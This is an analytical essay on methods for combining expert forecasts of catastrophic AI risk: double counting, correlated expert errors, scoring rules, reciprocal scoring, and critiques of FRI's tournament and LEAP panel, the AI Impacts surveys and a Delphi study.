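Now let the panel read the 20% and average it in, without the integrator knowing. The panel reports *y* = (*s* + *x*)/2, which is already the best available answer. The integrator sees that *y* has a variance of 1/2 and *s* has a variance of 1, assumes that they are independent, and therefore gives *y* twice the weight:

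(2*y* + *s*)/3 = (2*s* + *x*)/3 = −2.22, or about 9.8%.

The stakeholders now have two-thirds of the weight, although nobody chose that weighting. The integrator also overestimates the result's reliability. The integrator reports a variance of 1/3, which would be correct if the two estimates, with variances of 1/2 and 1, were independent. The true variance is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, so the result is less reliable than the combination the integrator started with, which had variance 1/2, even though the integrator reports an improvement.

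If the errors are normally distributed, the integrator would publish a 95% interval from about 3.4% to 25%. The interval should run from about 2.5% to 32%, and the narrower one would contain the truth only about 87% of the time. Double counting could still bring a single estimate closer to the truth, for example if the real probability were 10%. But the integrator could not know this, and over many assessments double counting would do worse than stopping at 6.7%.

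The damage depends on how many panelists used the stakeholders' forecast and on what the integrator does next. The table uses the same starting figures, with every panelist's independent estimate set at 2%. In the second row, the integrator averages the five panelists' log-odds before combining the average with *s*.

| What happens | Stakeholders' share of the weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Either sound design | 50% | 6.7% |
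| Only the collector averages in the 20%, and the integrator weights panel and stakeholders equally | 55% | 7.5% |
| The whole panel averages in the 20%, and the integrator gives the panel double weight | 67% | 9.8% |
| The whole panel averages in the 20%, and the integrator weights panel and stakeholders equally | 75% | 11.8% |

A contaminated panelist who keeps quiet moves the result by less than a point here. Most of the danger comes from what she passes on to the other four panelists.

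In theory, an integrator can correct the double count afterwards. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* develops a model for merging experts' distributions that allows for dependence between them. In the example, an integrator who knew that the panel had given half its weight to *s* could work out that the correlation between the errors of *y* and *s* is about 0.71. The best additional weight for *s* would then be zero, and the answer would return to 6.7%. But no panelist can report that she gave the stakeholders 50% rather than 30%, and an integrator who guesses the weight replaces the double count with an error that is harder to detect. It is much easier to choose one design before the first interview and tell the integrator which was chosen.

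The invented institute needs the separate design because it wants to treat agreement as a reason for confidence. If it only wanted the best single estimate, it could reasonably let the panel read everything, as long as it gave up the comparison.

### Errors shared through common sources

Keeping the forecasts away from the panel doesn't make the panel independent of the stakeholders. An engineer at an AI developer and a security researcher on the panel may both have read the same incident report. If the report exaggerates how much the attackers relied on AI, both their estimates will be too high, and an integrator who combines them will count the report twice.

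The panelists can share errors with each other in the same way. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite the usual reasons: experts see the same data, have similar training and use similar methods. In their mathematical model, each expert forms an opinion by weighting a set of cues, such as test results, with some random error. Experts' opinions become more alike when the cues overlap in what they indicate, when experts weight them similarly and when experts have access to more of them. Their opinions become less alike when experts make more random errors, so a careless panel can look more independent than a careful one.

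Shared errors make a panel smaller than its list of members suggests. The earlier formula for the standard deviation of a panel's average also gives a number of experts. Its square, the variance, is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* for *n* experts with equal variances and correlations. With *k* independent experts, it would be σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

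*k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten experts whose estimates have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 10/3.7, or 2.7, independent experts. A hundred provide about as much as 3.3, so the additional ninety contribute about as much as half of one independent expert. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent experts approaches an upper limit of 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. Looking for somebody who relies on different evidence would probably cost less than recruiting ninety more experts.

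The result goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), who showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They described the upper limits as "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu state the formula in this form and credit it to Clemen and Winkler. Real panels don't have equal variances and correlations, and Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reports that some cases have an exact equivalent number and others have only upper and lower bounds.

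Any value of ρ for an AI panel is an assumption, because the formula as used here needs correlations between forecasters' errors. Measuring those requires known outcomes, and there are none for catastrophic AI risks. Broomell and Budescu list correlations between the forecasts themselves. These averaged 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, and ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. If ρ were 0.60, no panel, however large, would be equivalent to more than 1.7 independent people. But accurate forecasters also agree closely, so a high correlation between forecasts doesn't show that their errors are shared. The formula is still useful for seeing what follows if ρ is 0.1 or 0.5.

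Reading the stakeholders' forecast also correlates the panelists' errors with one another. Suppose each of the five panelists, rather than the panel as a whole, has an independent error with variance 1. Without the forecast, the average of their estimates has a variance of 1/5, or 0.20. Then all of them read the stakeholders' forecast, which also has a variance of 1, and each averages it with her own estimate. This makes sense for each panelist alone, because it cuts the variance of her estimate from 1 to 1/2. But half of every estimate now comes from the same number, so the panelists' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the panel's average rises to 0.30, making the panel less accurate even though each panelist has become more accurate.

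With six equally reliable pieces of evidence, the stakeholders' forecast should have received a sixth of the weight, which would have reduced the variance to about 0.17. It received half because each of the five panel members treated it as one of only two pieces of evidence. Letting the panel read the forecasts is therefore sound only if its members decide together how much weight to give them. If members decide separately and their estimates are then averaged, the stakeholders can have far too much influence, even when the integrator adds nothing at the end.

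### Leaving the collector out

If an institute learns too late that a panelist conducted the interviews, it can at least recalculate the result without her. Suppose the five final estimates are 2%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 15%, and the 15% is hers. Removing her estimate lowers the mean from 5.2% to 2.75%, but the median only from 3% to 2.5%.

The integrator should run the same calculation for the other four panelists, since removing anyone changes the result a little. Removing one of those who said 2% raises the mean to 6%, the largest change any of the four can cause. Removing the collector moves the mean by 2.45 points, about three times as much. Her removal stands out less in the median, which falls to 2.5% whether she or the panelist who said 4% is removed. A sponsor who has to report one number would be safer with the median, although it would also give the collector's estimate little weight if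 she were the only one who was right.

She might be. A large shift shows that the result depends heavily on her, but not why. The numbers would be the same if she had reached 15% through her own tests without ever speaking to a stakeholder. The institute should therefore publish both results instead of quietly choosing the lower one. Before anyone sees the estimates, it should also decide which role overlaps call for the check. Otherwise the integrator will be tempted to investigate only panelists whose numbers are inconvenient.

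Reducing her weight instead of removing her could have nearly the same effect. Cooke and Goossens quote a passage from the report NUREG/CR-6372 suggesting that an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 rather than 1/5, if the aim is to represent the overall community of experts. With that weight on the 15%, the mean would be about 2.9%. The rule also considers how many other experts share a view, not whether stakeholders influenced it, so a collector who had absorbed everything the stakeholders told her and then said 3% would keep her full weight.

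Neither method can undo the effect of what she said in the discussion. If she told her colleagues that the developers' engineers were privately worried, that remark may have raised their estimates from, say, 1%, 1%, 2% and 3% to 2%, 2%, 3% and 4%. Removing her estimate would then leave a mean of 2.75%, a percentage point above the 1.75% they would have given without her. In the groups of 40 that Becker and colleagues built around one person, deleting that person's final answer would have removed only one answer from the average, but the other 39 people had already changed theirs.

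Comparing the panel's mean with and without the collector's estimate can give the most reassuring result when she has influenced the other panelists most. If she says 10% and persuades the others so well that they say 9%, 10%, 10% and 11%, the mean is 10% with or without her. The check easily detects a panelist whose estimate is far from everyone else's, but it misses one who has persuaded the others to agree with her.

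The integrator needs the other panelists' estimates from before she spoke to measure her influence on them, and she can collect these in a private first round. Comparing them with the final estimates would show the move from 1.75% to 2.75%, but not how much of it came from good evidence and how much from her authority. First estimates aren't always independent, though. In the Zurich experiment, students' first answers seemed less varied on the questions where others would later see them, and Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people may have felt uneasy about publishing an answer far from everyone else's. So the panelists should know when they write their first estimates that only the integrator will read them.

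## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

A private first round prevents a panelist from seeing other people's forecasts, but it gives her no special reason to think hard or report what she really believes. Forecasting tournaments provide that incentive by scoring each forecast against what later happens. Scoring works well for next year's events but badly for distant catastrophes, so organisers have also tried paying people to predict each other's forecasts.

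### What a score protects against

A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that the probability is *p* but reports *r* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

She can't change the first term on the right, but she can make the second zero by reporting *r* = *p*. Statisticians call a score *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. An engineer who believes that the risk of a $10 billion attack is 25% but says 5% would add 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected score. Whether that deters the engineer depends on how the prize compares with the value of keeping regulators away.

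Scoring also discourages lazy guesses and forces the organiser to define the event exactly, but it does nothing to keep a panel independent. A panelist who wants a good score should use everything she has heard, including twelve interviews her colleagues never saw.

The invented institute could score its panel at the start of 2031. If no such attack has happened, a panelist who said 2% gets 0.0004 and the collector who said 15% gets a worse score, 0.0225. She would probably score worse than the panelist even if 15% had been exactly right, because an event with that probability usually doesn't happen. For rarer events, the score hardly separates good forecasts from bad ones. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% is ten times too high, but her expected score is only 0.00008 worse than if she had said 0.1%.

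Forecasts of distant events also take a long time to score. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues drew on research that began in 1988 and was extended in 1997, and they did their analysis in 2022 and 2023. A government that wanted to know in 1988 which forecasters to trust would have waited 34 years to find out. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, because nobody would be left to pay or collect the prize, so a forecaster who cared only about the money should put the probability at zero.

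### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the largest attempt to forecast such risks, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. A call for applicants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Applicants first answered questions about their views on existential risk. Organisers can use such answers to balance a panel, but people who already think about extinction are more likely to apply.

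Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, describes a four-stage process. Participants made individual forecasts and refined them while working in teams, and each team wrote up the main arguments behind its members' numbers. FRI offered prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy, because it wanted participants to improve each other's forecasts. The groups were therefore meant to influence each other, so close final medians wouldn't have counted as independent confirmation.

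In fact the superforecasters and the experts finished far apart, and months of debate had not brought them together. Hadshar gives these medians, in which "experts" means the 30 or so specialists in AI:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
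| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts may have given higher figures partly because they expected powerful AI sooner, but the groups also disagreed about what would happen once it existed. A survey after the tournament partially tested this by asking participants to assume that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

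FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* has since scored 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and finds superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, which supports using a panel. But the medians didn't beat a simple extrapolation of past trends, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

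A sponsor therefore can't use the early scores to choose between the 0.38% and 3% forecasts. Even if the more accurate forecasters had all been on one side, their skill at three-year questions might not extend to eighty-year ones.

### Paying people to predict each other

For questions about years after 2030, the tournament used *reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger and colleagues had proposed in 2021. In the simplest version, the organiser divides the forecasters into two groups, asks each person to predict the other group's median, and pays people according to how close their predictions came. The organiser can do this as soon as everyone has answered, without waiting until 2100. In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, so a superforecaster could earn a better score by understanding her own group.

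The method relies on each group expecting the other to take the question seriously. Suppose a superforecaster studies the evidence and arrives at 1%. If she thinks the experts are careful and know roughly what she knows, 1% is also a sensible prediction of their median. The experts reason about her group in the same way, so everyone has a reason to study the risk. But if she thinks the experts share some bias, she does better by predicting the biased figure, so it helps to record her own forecast separately, as the tournament did.

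The weakness is that payment depends only on how closely people's predictions match. If a person predicts *r* and the other group's median is *m*, her error is (*r* − *m*)², which is zero whenever the two are equal. Both groups could agree to answer 10% to every question and get perfect scores without knowing anything about AI. They would score better than honest groups, whose predictions always miss by a little, and nobody could gain by breaking the agreement alone. The organiser therefore needs to prevent the groups from coordinating. Keeping them from talking stops an explicit deal, but they could still converge on a well-known published figure. Asking about less familiar events and not telling either group who is in the other can make that harder.

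Hadshar reports that people with high reciprocal scores in the 2022 tournament tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts. For superforecasters, the corresponding medians were 0.088% and 0.38%. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, this favours the lower estimates. Hadshar cites some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones, and the top fifth of AI experts was only five people.

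There are also more mundane explanations. Superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. As Hadshar acknowledges, superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so they may have known what their friends thought. People also tend to assume that others are somewhat like them. Participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, which would lower their reciprocal scores whether or not they were right to worry.

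Reciprocal scoring would be almost useless for the invented institute because its roles overlap. If it paid the five panelists for predicting the stakeholders' median, the specialist who interviewed all twelve stakeholders could calculate it from her notes and win every time, so her score would not measure her forecasting skill.

### What a lasting disagreement shows

FRI investigated the gap further in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. According to its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI recruited 22 people for two groups that disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by the wider effective altruism community and by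 staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They also looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would do most to change their minds about 2100. These questions would usually resolve by 2030.

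The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. In percentage points, the gap shrank by a fifth, nearly all because the concerned group's median fell. On the log-odds scale, it shrank by only 8%. The concerned group moved about 5% of the original distance and the sceptics about 3%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. FRI found that each group could summarise the other's case well, although a commenter on its post pointed out that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary.

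People in the experiment by Becker and colleagues readily moved towards strangers' numbers when estimating how many sweets were in a jar. FRI's participants spent two months with the opposing number and barely moved, but they had thought about AI before, and FRI had chosen them because they disagreed. Anyone whom the usual arguments could persuade had probably changed sides already and so was less likely to qualify. An economist who has never considered the question may be much more prone to anchoring.

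The gap between the groups is also little evidence of independence within them. Concerned participants who came through the same network may have read the same essays and know the same people, so their errors may be correlated. FRI found that one highly informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. That could be reasonable, since a colleague's change of mind is evidence, but a sponsor shouldn't treat eleven people as eleven separate sources if they are all ready to follow one another.

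An average of the two groups' forecasts would also depend on the proportions the recruiters chose. If each person gave their group's final median, the mean of all 22 would be about 10%. With four sceptics for every concerned participant, it would be about 4%. Equal groups made sense for FRI, which wanted to understand a disagreement, but a sponsor who wants a single estimate needs a reason for the mix that doesn't depend on what the recruits already believe.

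The funder's part in recruitment is also a kind of role overlap. Open Philanthropy's staff were well placed to find capable people who were worried about AI, and nothing suggests that they meant to bias the result, but the 20% partly reflects whom they know and respect. In the same discussion, one commenter argued that people who work on AI safety would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas superforecasters would lose little by admitting to a risk of 2% or 3%. That seems a fair reason to examine the concerned group's motives, but it isn't evidence of which estimate is closer to the truth. Superforecasters also have habits of thought to defend, such as assuming that the world usually changes slowly.

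Some of the disagreement was about dates. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. When FRI asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%.

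FRI expects one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap when it resolves in 2030, so most of the disagreement should remain even after the near-term forecasts are scored.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Tournament participants disband when the tournament ends, whereas a standing panel keeps questioning the same people. In June 2025 FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks its members five or six forecasting questions about once a month and is due to run for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answered.

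Twenty of the 339 experts, or about 6%, worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Using a broader list of top AI labs, Murphy and colleagues found that the labs employed 18% of invitees but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. People with ties to effective altruism, which FRI defined broadly enough to include anyone working mainly on AI safety, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues then weighted the answers to make the respondents resemble the invitees. This raised the lab employees' share to 16% and lowered the share of people with effective altruism ties to 12%, but did not change the main results.

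Weighting corrects how much each type of person counts, but it can't supply the views of people who didn't take part. If the engineers who know most about unreleased models decline, giving more weight to colleagues who responded won't recover what those engineers know.

The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant. This is some evidence that working in the industry doesn't strongly bias an anonymous panelist, although most of the industry group worked outside the five companies. All four groups could still share the same mistake.

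FRI writes the questions, drawing on research papers, prediction platforms, public statements by leading figures in AI, an academic advisory board and the respondents themselves. In the first survey, for instance, panelists described the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in their own words. FRI turned their answers into a list, and in the second survey it asked panelists what share of the panel would consider each limitation serious at the end of 2030.

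Professors at universities such as Princeton and Stanford co-wrote the paper, and the panel recruits professors too. That doesn't mean that any author or adviser also answers the surveys. A panel that copies this design could state whether any of them do, and keep people from forecasting on questions they drafted. A complete ban on people answering questions they suggested would be harder, because it would also stop FRI from using its respondents' ideas in this way.

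Question writers can influence every panelist through the background information. For a question about how many American work hours generative AI would assist, FRI showed respondents a starting figure of 2%, taken from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18% for 2030, and nobody can tell what it would have been if respondents had seen the higher figure. Without any figure, each panelist would have had to find one or make one up, which could be worse. An organiser could instead show different baselines to randomly chosen panelists and measure how much the answers change.

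Murphy and colleagues pay experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. They acknowledge that large prizes for the top few can encourage extreme forecasts. Someone who always gives a sensible middling answer will rarely come first, so an extreme forecast can offer a better chance of winning.

Asking the same people again has an advantage over one-off surveys of researchers, in which a change in the median may only mean that different people replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeating questions may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise, and to identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel first repeated a forecast in its eighth survey, when panelists again predicted AI's effect on society by 2040, about a year after their original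 forecasts (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

By the time panelists answer a question again, however, they could have read the panel's earlier results. FRI wants participants to compare their forecasts with other people's, and they may learn from doing so. But if the forecasts move closer together over several years, the panelists may have learned the same thing about AI or merely drifted towards the published median. FRI could partly tell these explanations apart by putting the repeated questions to some new recruits who promise not to look up the earlier results first.

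### Questions that the panel will settle itself

FRI plans to settle most of its questions with outside data, such as official employment figures. If the data never appear, it may ask the panelists for their best estimate of the true value on the relevant date. Other questions are about the panel's own opinions. In the first survey, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each description as the best match. The panelists will vote on this in December 2030.

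According to the original report, the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A blogger known as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that FRI had asked a different question. The 23% was a forecast of a share of votes, not the probability that progress will be rapid or that "rapid" will win the vote.

Suppose a panelist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The share she should expect is then

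0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

FRI scores such answers by squared error, so 35% is also her best answer. If FRI used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. Another panelist might be certain that progress won't be rapid but expect 23% of his colleagues to say that it was. He would answer 23%, the figure that the report presented as the average expert's probability.

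Probably few respondents worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the respondents thought they were answering. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress and might have pushed the forecasts up.

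FRI corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also defended asking about a vote, which is easy to count. A forecast about progress itself would be hard to score, because people may disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that a panelist who will choose "rapid" whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what the others will choose. He also thought the mistake had no large effect on the report's results. titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but this was one of the few questions, out of 18, about AI progress in general. The proposed remedy was to ask panelists directly for their probability and then add a question about the vote that FRI can score. That seems right, since it would take a minute of each panelist's time and give readers the number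 that most of them want.

The people who predicted the vote will also cast it, so better wording wouldn't make it an independent check. One panelist among 339 can change the result by only about 0.3 percentage points, so few will vote strategically. Shared habits of thought are a bigger problem. If the panelists have spent five years overlooking the same kind of progress, they may also overlook it when they vote, which would make their forecasts look accurate.

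Forecasters also have to guess who will be voting. The question described a panel in which 40% of the experts were computer scientists and 15% came from industry, but computer scientists and industry experts each made up 22% of those who answered the first three surveys. FRI promised to recruit a panel with the original proportions if the membership changed significantly. To check the panel's judgement, FRI could give the same three descriptions to separate experts who have never seen the forecasts.

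### Forecasters who measure or influence the outcome

Outside data don't solve the problem if a forecaster helps produce them. One LEAP question asked for the best score an AI model would achieve on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch's published figures determine the correct answer. FRI also invited Epoch's research staff to join the panel, and Epoch is among the employers with the most panelists in the policy group.

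An Epoch employee might know a result before its publication or help decide which tests to run. FRI has some protection against an employee's influence over testing. Its own staff confirm the published score, and if Epoch changes the original problems, FRI can have Epoch or an outside contractor test models on the old set. If no credible report exists, FRI will consult at least three experts outside the panel.

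Panelists can also decline a question because they have inside information, and Murphy and colleagues report that several have done so. They mention this when explaining why they don't exclude people merely for finishing a survey quickly, since skipping questions saves time. Epoch's staff may have skipped the FrontierMath question because they had inside information. But leaving this decision to each panelist relies on all of them using the same standard for when to decline.

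The panel's eighth survey raised a similar issue by asking about the *time horizon* published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's staff choose the tasks and the statistical method, so they would know much more than other forecasters about the likely next figure. They could also affect it without being dishonest. A researcher who has forecast ten hours and gets forty may look for a bug, but may look less hard if the first result is eleven. The collector in the stakeholder interviews has the same problem, but with a person's answers instead of a model's results.

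Employees of AI developers can sometimes change the events they forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, LEAP's fourth survey asked about technology companies' valuations and hiring. Few panelists could move a company's valuation, but a manager may well know next year's hiring plan or have written it. Scoring can give such panelists a further reason to influence the outcome. Suppose an engineer gives a 90% chance that her team will release a model by December. Her Brier score will be 0.01 if the team meets the deadline and 0.81 if it doesn't, so she has a small extra reason to hurry the safety tests. Her salary and her colleagues' opinion would matter far more to her than LEAP's payments, but a large prize or a public ranking could change that.

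Excluding all insiders would avoid these problems, but the panel would lose forecasters who often have the best evidence. It could also bias the result. If the only engineers who skip a question are those who have seen an alarming test, the panel's median will be too low, and readers won't know why. An organiser could instead accept insiders' forecasts on outcomes they can measure or influence, make those forecasts ineligible for prizes, and publish the median with and without them. The people who measure an outcome should settle on their method before anyone forecasts it, and someone who hasn't forecast it should check the result.

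## Expert surveys and Delphi studies of AI risk

Large surveys limit any one insider's influence. A respondent who exaggerates by 50 percentage points moves the average of 1,500 answers by only 0.03 points. Respondents also answer separately, so nobody can persuade the others during the survey. But the organisers decide whom to invite and how to word the question, and a larger sample doesn't reduce the effect of either choice.

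### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, has asked researchers who publish at the main AI venues how fast they expect AI to progress and how good or bad the results may be. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The latest edition, which came out in September 2026, had 1,580 respondents.

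Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and invited people at 19,874 email addresses. All of them were supposed to have published in 2023 at one of five conferences or in one journal. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. A year earlier, it had received replies from 15% of 18,459 working addresses, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

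With a 10% response rate, the views of people who didn't answer could matter more than the views of those who did. The average respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3%. If the other 90% would have given an average half as high, the figure for everyone invited would be about 10%, though there is no evidence that they would have. In 2023 the organisers found that most of the groups they could compare had replied at similar rates, but they couldn't check whether people who didn't reply held different opinions from those who did.

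The bias could run in more than one direction. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, however, warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These optimists might expect powerful AI sooner without expecting it to do harm. Either way, most respondents have careers in the field they are assessing, which gives them reasons to think AI is important and perhaps also reasons to think it is safe.

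The survey probably has too few staff from the leading AI companies, who have the largest stake. Portfolio reports that the organisers think these staff are under-represented because their companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. Having fewer of them reduces one conflict of interest, but it also leaves out some people who have seen unreleased systems. It may also shift the results. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, and found the academics more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. Twenty-five interviews can't establish the size of that gap, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found few significant differences between its groups. Publishing results separately for company staff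 and academics would still let readers check whether the two groups differ.

Respondents who answer separately may still know how others answered. Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the first edition became the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Anyone who answered in 2024 could have read their colleagues' answers from 2023, and some must have. The organisers could have asked respondents whether they remembered an earlier result, then compared those who did with those who didn't.

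### How much the wording changes

AI Impacts asked about powerful AI in two ways. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in the first survey. It also asked when every occupation could be automated, and the combined forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2098.

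An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do all tasks should be able to do all jobs, perhaps after some delay, but the 56 years between the two forecasts is hard to defend. According to Portfolio, the organisers aren't sure why the gap is so large. Differences in the definitions may explain part of it. The forecast for tasks moved by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, so the choice of question changed the date about three times as much as eight years of AI progress did. A collector could therefore alarm or reassure a panel without misquoting anyone, by choosing which of the two dates to put in her summary.

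Answers to the extinction question seem less sensitive, at least to small changes in the question. The median answer was 10% in 2024, up from 5% in 2023. The pooled mean for three versions of the question was 18.2%, almost the same as the 18.3% for the general version, and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 question. Grace defends the survey's methods by pointing out that AI Impacts asked about such outcomes in four ways that year and got similar medians.

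Her reply addresses the wording, but not the suspicion that any question about extinction makes people take it more seriously. To test that, an organiser would have to let some respondents raise the subject themselves. Portfolio mentions a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that came close to this. It asked an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. The two results don't contradict each other, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and spend more time worrying about deepfakes. In the AI Impacts survey itself, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. But a sponsor who saw only the 3% would get a different idea of what researchers think from one who saw only the 18%.

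### The Delphi study of 24 risks

In a Delphi study the experts are supposed to influence each other, and the organisers decide how. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round study of 272 experts, run in late 2025 by researchers mostly at the University of Queensland and MIT. In September the experts rated the risks and could add their reasons. In October they saw histograms of everyone's ratings and the anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. They did the same in November with October's results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

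The researchers put a summary, written with help from language models, above the comments. A summary can mislead every expert in the same way, and a collector's summary of stakeholder interviews carries the same risk. Here the experts also received the raw comments, so they could check the summary. The histograms showed them how far the panel disagreed, which an average would have hidden.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios for the next five years. In "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The table gives the average probability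 of catastrophe for four of the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%. With mitigations, five were still above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The researchers deliberately left the mitigations vague because they feared that a precise figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the experts. As a result, one expert may have imagined an international treaty and another a few extra safety tests. The fall from 21.5% to 12% is therefore an average over unspecified policies, and a government can't tell which policies it would have to adopt to achieve that reduction.

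These figures are far higher than the medians for 2030 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but much of the difference comes from the definitions, since a catastrophe in the tournament meant around 800 million deaths rather than one million. The Delphi researchers acknowledge that their panelists are specialists in AI risk with no known record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried than other experts.

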